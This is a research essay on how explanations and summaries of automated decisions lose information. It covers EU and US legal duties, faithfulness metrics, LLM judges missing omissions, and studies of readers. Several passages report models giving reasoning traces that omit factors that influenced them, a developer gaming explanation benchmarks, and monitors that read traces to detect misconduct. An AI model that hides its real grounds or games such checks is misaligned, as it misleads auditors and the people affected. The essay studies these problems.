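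The 56 per cent is a maximum, not an average. A rise in overall accuracy also does not show that the added fact affected every answer. A model may have answered some questions correctly without needing it, so some of the omissions could be harmless. Still, the gains are large enough to show that the models often used the fact, and an auditor has little reason to investigate further when a trace contains no mistakes. A language model's trace for the housing file might contain a correct argument that the savings exceed the limit but omit a caseworker's hostile note that also influenced the model.

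*Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that omitting a factor that influenced the output is more dangerous than adding one that didn't. I find this convincing when the explanation is used for auditing. An auditor who sees an applicant's postcode in a trace can change it, rerun the model and rule it out if the model didn't use it, but may never think to test a postcode that the model used and the trace omitted.

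It is less convincing for the applicant, who can't run the model. If the letter wrongly listed her changes of address as a reason, she might spend the appeal period collecting old tenancy agreements instead of a new bank statement. Enough irrelevant reasons could also make the real one hard to find.

Much of the disagreement disappears once each side says who the reader is. Miller writes about everyday explanations of particular events, while the post on asymmetric risks is about monitoring AI systems. The housing office could largely satisfy both sides by sending the applicant a short letter and giving the auditor every factor with its points. A conflict remains when the applicant has to be her own auditor, for example because she suspects that the office used a forbidden ground and nobody else is checking. She then needs both a short text she can understand and enough detail to discover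 what it leaves out.

Neither a list of the main causes nor a complete list of influences would reliably include the date of the bank statement, because the date did not cause the refusal.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires explanations to be informative and short. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 12(1) requires organisations to provide this information in a concise, intelligible form and in plain language.

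In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how these duties fit together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

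An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced each value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so she could check the company's account.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned from the right's purpose, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A formula may include every factor the model used without helping someone work out which one to dispute, and a description of every step may be too long to help either. The court added that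 a company must explain its system even if it is complicated.

The judgment draws on all three tests. The explanation must describe what the company actually did and let the person understand which personal data it used, which is close to the reliance test. The Vienna court could also find it sufficient to inform her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the reversal test. The reason for both is to help her contest the decision. The housing office might meet these requirements with a letter like this:

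> We used your savings, payslips, changes of address and length of residence. We would have approved your application if your savings had been €16,000 or less, or if you had sent a payslip for June.

The letter still omits the date of the bank statement. The GDPR partly makes up for this because Article 15 also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which lets them check whether it is correct. A short explanation can safely leave out more when the reader can get the source record, although she must think to ask for it.

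If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the applicant may receive.

The rules on automated decisions can apply even when one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA*, under which a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

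Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which an AI system only advises. It gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The article doesn't define "main elements", so a housing office could reasonably argue about whether the changes of address are among them.

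The date from which the right applies is not entirely clear. Under the Act's original timetable, it was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed duties for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed delaying the Annex III duties until 2 December 2027 unless it confirmed earlier that compliance tools were ready, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

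The requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III of the Act, while the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. The right therefore seems to have kept its original date and to apply already. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a public body could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

### What US credit law requires

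In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants reasons when they refuse credit. The statement must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). In its official *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a particular number of reasons or set a limit, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason.

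The comments accept several ways of finding the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. If the housing office did this, with the invented averages below, it would get the following order:

| Factor | Her points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing payslip | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Savings | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 0 | −8 | 8 |
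| Changes of address | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Length of residence added no points to her total, yet it ranks above the changes of address, which added 10. Many other applicants had lived in the city for five years and received the deduction, so she did badly by comparison. Whether a model "relied on" a fact can therefore depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The comments also allow a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, which could change the order.

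Under Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and it must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see its relevance. Regulation B is closest to the reliance test because the applicant learns which factors counted most. The applicant may not learn what change would have led to approval, though the CJEU suggested that this information could be enough of an explanation.

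The CFPB has withdrawn guidance on these notices without changing the basic duty. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders using AI not to choose reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. The Bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the Bureau did not dispute their content in the notice, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation* by NCLC, a consumer law centre. The official comments still require reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

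*CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (Orrick, 2026) describes the three main changes made to Regulation B by a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In one, the CFPB removed provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. None of the three concerns the statement of reasons, but this one affects what applicants can do with it. Suppose a lender's reliance on length of residence leads it to refuse more applicants from one ethnic group. An applicant who learns this now has less support for a challenge under the federal regulation, so the fact is less useful to her than it was before the rule, even though the lender's model is the same.

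From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in December that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. A bank customer refused because of an out-of-date balance should find the wrong figure in the data. The date of the balance may still be missing if the model never processed it, because the requirement covers data the AI used.

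## Measuring what a summary has lost

Once a developer has decided which facts are material, someone has to check that the shortened text still contains them. A tester with access to the model can run it on the shortened text and see whether the decision changes. Anyone else has to compare the explanation with the source record or with a list of what the explanation should contain.

### Running the model on part of the file

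DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for passages that a system picks out as the grounds for a decision. Both use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its original decision:

> sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the summary alone

> comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the summarised passages

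A good summary has a high comprehensiveness score but, confusingly, a low sufficiency score. Sufficiency depends on the gap between the model's outputs for the summary and the full text, as does DecSum's similar faithfulness loss.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the summary consists of passages about the applicant's income and two missed payments, copied from the file.

| Text given to the model | Confidence in refusal | Score |
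|---|---|---|
| Full file | 0.90 | |
| Summary alone | 0.86 | Sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 |
| File without the summarised passages | 0.70 | Comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

Given only the summary, the model is almost as confident as it was originally, so the summary contains nearly enough to account for the refusal. Removing the summary's passages from the file lowers the confidence by 0.20, but the model would still refuse the loan, which suggests that something else in the file also counts against the applicant.

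The model's confidence may hold because the same fact appears elsewhere in the record. If the missed payments are also listed in a credit report, deleting one mention leaves the other, and comprehensiveness stays low even if the payments decided the case. Repetition is common in real records. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that 32 per cent of the facts they mapped in a set of clinical notes appeared in more than one place. The tester could remove every mention of the payments and run the model again. If the confidence stayed at 0.70, the summary would probably be missing a separate ground for refusal.

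A lower sufficiency score is usually better, but a score below zero can mean that the summary left out evidence against the decision. If the model's confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on the summary alone, sufficiency would be −0.07, perhaps because the summary omitted a recent pay rise that had counted in the applicant's favour.

The scores mean little without a baseline, because some models' outputs change a lot after any deletion. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored words chosen at random. On film reviews, they tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by varying the text and recording how the output changes. The words it selected averaged 0.093 for sufficiency and 0.187 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 for random words. Words selected by attention weight were a closer match than LIME's to the words people had marked, but removing them affected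 the model's output less (a comprehensiveness score of 0.129).

Like DecSum, both scores rely on the model handling fragments of text sensibly. A loan file with no income section might look like an incomplete application, which is also a reason to refuse it. The confidence could then stay at 0.70 even if low income had been the main reason for the refusal.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit this. The researchers added a component that detects whether the input is a full text or a fragment, so the system can respond differently to each. On a set of yes/no questions, the two scores, combined so that higher is better, rose from 0.04 to 0.98 for one standard way of choosing words, and from −0.05 to 0.77 even for words chosen at random. The system's accuracy on full texts did not change. A good score is therefore weak evidence if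 the developer knew about the test and had a reason to pass it.

DeYoung and colleagues designed the scores for copied passages. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends them to explanations in free text, but a tester has to work out which parts of the record a rewritten summary covers before removing those parts. Like the variance explained in activation reconstruction, the scores measure only the size of a loss, so a tester who gets 0.20 still doesn't know which fact is missing.

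### Comparing the texts

An applicant or a regulator can seldom rerun a bank's model, so most checks compare texts. Word overlap is the easiest check to compute and the crudest. "The applicant missed two payments" and "The applicant missed no payments" share four of their five words, so a score such as ROUGE would rate them as a close match.

An entailment check tests whether each statement in the summary follows from the file, so it should reject "no payments". It can also test the reverse, whether each sentence in the file follows from the summary. This finds omissions but flags far too many, because most sentences in a long file don't belong in a summary.

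A question-answering check generates questions from the file, such as "How many payments did the applicant miss?", and tests whether a model can answer them from the summary alone. A question the model can't answer points to an omission. But if no question is about the pay rise, the check won't detect that the summary left it out.

The most explicit method starts with a list of key facts and calculates two figures:

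> precision = correct statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

> recall = key facts in the summary ÷ all key facts on the list

Suppose the list for the loan has ten facts, and the summary makes six statements, each correctly giving a different fact from the list. Precision is 6 ÷ 6 = 1.0, so someone who checked only the summary's statements would give it a perfect score, but recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Deleting five of the six statements would leave precision at 1.0 and reduce recall to 0.1, so a developer who rewards precision alone has no reason to prefer the fuller version.

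Recall treats all the facts on the list as equally important. A summary of the kitchen-floor claim could include nine of the ten facts, omit the hospital stay and score 0.9. It would be better to report separately the loss of any fact that could change the decision.

Many developers now give the record and the summary to a language model, which acts as a judge and reports any problems. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, tested how well such judges find omissions in clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested eight judge designs on them. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

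Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't help much. Having the model first list the facts in the consultation, then check the note for each one, did help. A question such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. A system built this way flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the correct notes. A single prompt that set out the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent, so even the single prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when the note had lost the main statement of a fact but repeated the fact elsewhere, although readers lose least in that case.

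People may not be worse at catching omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors of each kind. The task was different, so the comparison is rough. The physicians also missed at least two thirds of both kinds, so their review was not much of a safeguard either.

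### Who writes the list

Recall depends on the list of key facts, and different readers need different lists. A summary of the rent-support case could score 1.0 against a list of the facts the model used, but lower against the applicant's list, which would include the date of the bank statement. An organisation that writes the list for its own decisions could also leave out facts it would rather not discuss.

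The usual shortcut is to take the facts from a summary written by an expert. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such summaries, all clinicians' notes from two public collections, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these discrepancies reflect a strict standard, since a concise note may properly leave things out. But if the expert omitted an allergy, a model gets no credit for including it and no penalty for leaving it out.

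Without further guidance, language models don't reliably judge what is important. When two models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different details.

Lawyers and doctors can also write a general checklist in advance. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used one with 26 items for lawsuits, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. In 78 per cent of cases, the experts' summaries contained facts that fitted none of the items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. A fixed checklist is good for comparing systems, but it is weakest on facts peculiar to one case, such as the date of a stale bank statement.

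### Findings without their limits

A summary can include every fact on a list and still omit the conditions attached to those facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models do this with scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), described it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

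One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the weekly doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention. If a checklist of key points included only "dulaglutide improved blood sugar control", this summary would pass as complete, so the checklist needs to include the limits too. An entailment check should catch the error, because a claim about treatment in general doesn't follow from a 26-week trial.

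Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 per cent contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries that did, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
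| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation worse for every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the main analysis. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the accuracy instruction produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a generalised claim, and a single such claim was enough for a summary to count as generalised.

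The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (4.85, with a margin of error from 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It also used only expert writers, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more often.

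The definition is strict, especially about tense. "Coffee did not result in more irregular heartbeats" counts as restricted and "coffee does not increase irregular heartbeats" as generalised, although many readers would barely notice the difference. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so every overgeneralised summary apparently included a change of tense. Some of these summaries also lost quantities or conditions, as with dulaglutide, but the percentages don't separate serious losses from grammatical ones.

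Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this work because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they generalised conclusions. That is a generous reading of the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was 40 per cent, twice that of the abstracts, a difference only just short of statistical significance. Their advice to use a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, has better support, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

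A later paper, *Generics in science communication* (2026), offers a possible reason for the tendency. Language models rated broad, unquantified claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

Newer models still overstate the evidence in their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that seven systems wrote from many online sources. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A language model then rated the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a rating of 3 or more counted as a material overstatement. On the largest of the four question sets, 27.4 per cent of conclusions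 from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 51.5 per cent from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.4 per cent from Gemini Deep Research. The share was at least 22 per cent for every system on every set.

Checking each claim against its citation would miss many of these cases. For example, one report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its rival. Two of the cited papers supported this, but the cited documents also contained results showing that it held only under certain conditions. These figures don't show whether models have improved since 2025, because they come from a model's judgement and because combining dozens of sources is harder than summarising one abstract. Claude did best in one study and OpenAI's models did best in the other, which suggests caution about choosing a model by its maker.

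### Omissions in medicine and law

Hospitals have produced some of the most useful measurements of omission, because doctors can say which missing facts would matter. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in the notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so a current model would probably do better. However, the physicians could comment only on the omissions they noticed.

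Published rates of omission vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things. Kahl and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 47 per cent of 100 emergency department summaries omitted relevant information, and another of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains that the second figure comes from annotations of individual sentences. The two may be closer than they look. If a record had 18 sentences that mattered, and each had a 3.45 per cent chance of dropping out independently, the chance of losing at least one would be

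> 1 − 0.9655¹⁸ = 0.47

A hospital choosing a tool should therefore ask for the share of patients whose summary lacks something important, rather than the rate per sentence, which makes the problem look smaller.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a way to list key facts without asking anyone to write them out. They used records of 5,000 hospital stays, each with a clinician's summary, to train a small model to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would cover in a summary. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks which of them the AI summary leaves out. The check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 US cents.

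Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician judged 5.6 of the ten clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 2.8. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. Summaries by a good recent model evidently still leave out things that doctors want to know, but the clinicians disagreed on half of the confirmed omissions, so any exact count is uncertain. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates per summary, or lower, because the researchers included no decoys to test whether the clinicians would accept a sentence that didn't matter.

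A model trained on past summaries also learns from their omissions. One physician in Kahl and colleagues' study noticed that a summary had omitted a severe premenstrual disorder, even though doctors had changed the patient's medication because of it. If clinicians have often left such conditions out of their own summaries, the model will rank those conditions as unimportant, and the check won't flag their absence.

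Clinicians' summaries are also an imperfect standard because they can leave out information themselves. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less. An organisation deciding whether to use a summariser needs to know how much its staff would omit under the same deadline.

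Legal records are much longer, and models do worse on them. Dou and colleagues had 12 models summarise 100 civil rights cases, each with about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of documents, and compared the results with experts' summaries item by item. The best model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3 per cent, even though its prompt defined all 26 checklist items. Its precision was 66.6 per cent. True statements that the expert left out lower precision as well as false ones, so the share of false statements may be less than a third.

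Models usually found the filing date but often missed settlements and related cases, which come up less often and take more reading to find. A settlement may well be the most important fact in a case that has one. Most models, though not GPT-5, also did worse on longer cases. When a model went through the documents in pieces and collected the checklist items as it went, recall was an average of 28 percentage points higher than in the leading models' ordinary summaries. A similar method helped the judges of clinical notes. The improvement suggests that models miss many of these facts because of how they search a long record, not because they can't recognise them.

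### What a summary of a trace can contain

Better summarising has a limit when the source record is a reasoning trace. Let D be the decision and the reasons behind it, T the trace, and S a summary that the summariser made from the trace alone. Then

> I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T)

where I is mutual information, as in the information bottleneck. The summary can't reveal more about the decision than the trace does, however good the summariser is. The limit doesn't apply to a summariser that also receives the case file or the model's activations, because these may contain information that the trace lacks.

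The inequality concerns the information in a text, but people differ in how much of it they can extract, so the trace is not always the better choice for a reader. Suppose that half of an insurer's refusals depend on a late report and half on the customer's postcode. The traces mention the postcode whenever it mattered, and the summariser keeps half of these mentions. A perfect reader notices every mention. A hurried reader notices only one in five in the long traces but reads the short summaries in full. Both assume that a refusal was due to the late report unless they see the postcode mentioned.

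| Reader | Text | Postcode cases identified | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Trace | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect | Summary | 50% | 75% |
| Hurried | Trace | 20% | 60% |
| Hurried | Summary | 50% | 75% |

The summaries contain less information than the traces, and the perfect reader does worse with them. The hurried reader does better with the summaries, because the summariser omits fewer mentions than that reader would overlook in the traces.

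Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a general theory of monitors, programs that read traces to detect misconduct. They prove that reading a trace can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy only if the trace contains information that the prompt doesn't. Real monitors fall short of the ideal because they may misunderstand what the trace implies about the model's answer, or understand the answer but misjudge whether it amounts to misconduct. A clear summary could reduce either kind of error for a human reader. For example, if the trace mentions a decisive postcode only in passing, the summary could state plainly that the postcode decided the case.

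This measure can't make up for a trace that omits the reason for a decision. If the insurer's traces never mentioned the postcode or gave any other sign of it, both readers would be right half the time, with or without a summary. If a summary made from such a trace did name the postcode, the summariser would have invented the reason, even if it happened to be true.

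## How short explanations affect readers' judgement

Few people will read a whole reasoning trace carefully. *ReTrace* (2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens for one small DeepSeek model on mathematics questions, which would take most people about 45 minutes to read. Traces can also be hard to follow. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, four of whom could not connect a trace's premises to its conclusions because the model kept correcting itself or jumping to another idea.

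In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 as the hardest to understand and the most demanding. They found summaries of the traces easier to follow and thought them more faithful. They probably rated the summaries as more faithful because they were clearly written, since a summary can't reveal more than its trace.

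In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries also help people reach better answers. They gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the American law school entrance test, with an AI chatbot to help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, similar to those commercial providers supply. A third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The chatbot answered five of the ten questions correctly.

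| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions people got right | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time for the study | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

Summaries raised readers' trust but not their scores. The margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3 of a question, so a large benefit is unlikely. People shown summaries also took the longest, although both groups shown reasoning had to answer extra rating questions after each problem.

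The low score for full traces is harder to interpret because that group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, as GPT-5 doesn't provide its full traces. The researchers chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but people could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better. Only 19 of the 183 people in the full-trace group described the trace as a burden in their comments. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to summarise them.

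### Judging answers that readers can't check

People can solve many logic questions for themselves, so Palod and colleagues studied what happens when readers have to rely on the explanation. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of them wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 US cents for each correct judgement.

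There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw the full trace, a summary of the trace in under 250 words, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments from the problem and the answer, without the trace. The researchers measured how often people's trust was misplaced:

> false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

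| Shown with the answer | Judged correctly | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first column, so no group did well.

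Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. People who saw the full trace accepted many more of the correct answers than people who saw none, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust and persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The researchers attribute the high false trust in the no-explanation group to limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

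The paper also describes the two-sided arguments as the only explanations that led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summaries had the same two effects to a lesser extent.

All of these differences could be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests. A standard formula gives the smallest difference between two groups that a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

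> detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √( 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the typical share of correct judgements, about 0.56, and n is the number of judgements in each group. The published percentages imply between 184 and 200 judgements per group. With n = 192, the detectable difference is 14 percentage points, but the largest difference in the first column is 6.6. The formula also treats every judgement as independent, although each person made eight, and someone inclined to trust the AI will tend to accept most of its answers. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the detectable difference would rise to about 18 points.

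People who saw a summary reportedly judged correctly 56.2 per cent of the time, 2.4 percentage points more than people who saw only the answer. A study would need more than 800 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the summary group's acceptance rates imply that 57.5 per cent of its judgements were correct. The two figures differ apparently because the paper's tables cover slightly different sets of responses.

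The figures for false trust are even less certain because they cover only the answers that people accepted. Without an explanation, 52 of the 110 accepted answers were wrong, compared with 51 of 117 with a summary. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so summaries could have reduced false trust a great deal or increased it somewhat.

The strongest sign of an effect on judgement is that people who saw the full trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers. On its own, that difference would just be statistically significant. But it is one of many possible comparisons, and accounting for each person making eight judgements would weaken the evidence.

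The finding on whether people felt the explanations helped is more secure. After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the full traces. The gap between the one-sided arguments and the full traces is too large to put down to chance. Yet the one-sided arguments contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers, since another model wrote them without seeing its reasoning. Participants evidently took a good argument for an answer as an account of how the model had reached it.

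People did not judge answers more accurately when they found the summary helpful. They accepted the answer 77.3 per cent of the time when they found the summary helpful and 25.0 per cent when they did not, but they were right about equally often (57.0 and 58.3 per cent). The summary may have persuaded them, but they rated it after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

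### Which errors readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people spot mistakes in an AI's explanation. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step and hidden the gap, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

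| Version of the reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest to notice, even though readers had the picture and the description in front of them. An applicant who receives only a refusal letter may have nothing to compare it with. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating. If so, 39.4 per cent underestimates how many readers noticed the gap, though not how many objected to it.

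Omissions did more damage than contradictions or invented details, mainly because more readers missed them. Park and colleagues found that 27.5 per cent of readers missed an omission and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for invented details. Among only the readers who missed the error, the figures were closer together, at roughly 45, 47 and 39 per cent.

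The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4 per cent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. Their trust in the system hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

The average of these percentages is close to the average for all four versions and well below the average for the three flawed ones, so the percentages seem to include the sound explanations. Part of the drop may therefore be a fall in false alarms. The result still matters for sentence compression, which tends to delete hedges. But Park and colleagues changed the wording without shortening the text, so they did not test what happens when a summariser removes hedges and details together.

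Readers reported more errors when they disliked the verdict. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4 per cent reported an error in sound reasoning and 31 per cent in reasoning with a missing step. When it went against the label, the figures were 27 and 48 per cent. The gap between sound and incomplete reasoning was 27 points when the verdict matched the label and 21 when it didn't, so disagreement made people report more errors without making them better at finding omissions. Some of the errors reported in sound reasoning may be reasonable objections, since an argument for a dubious moral verdict can deserve suspicion even if no one has altered it.

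### Giving both sides

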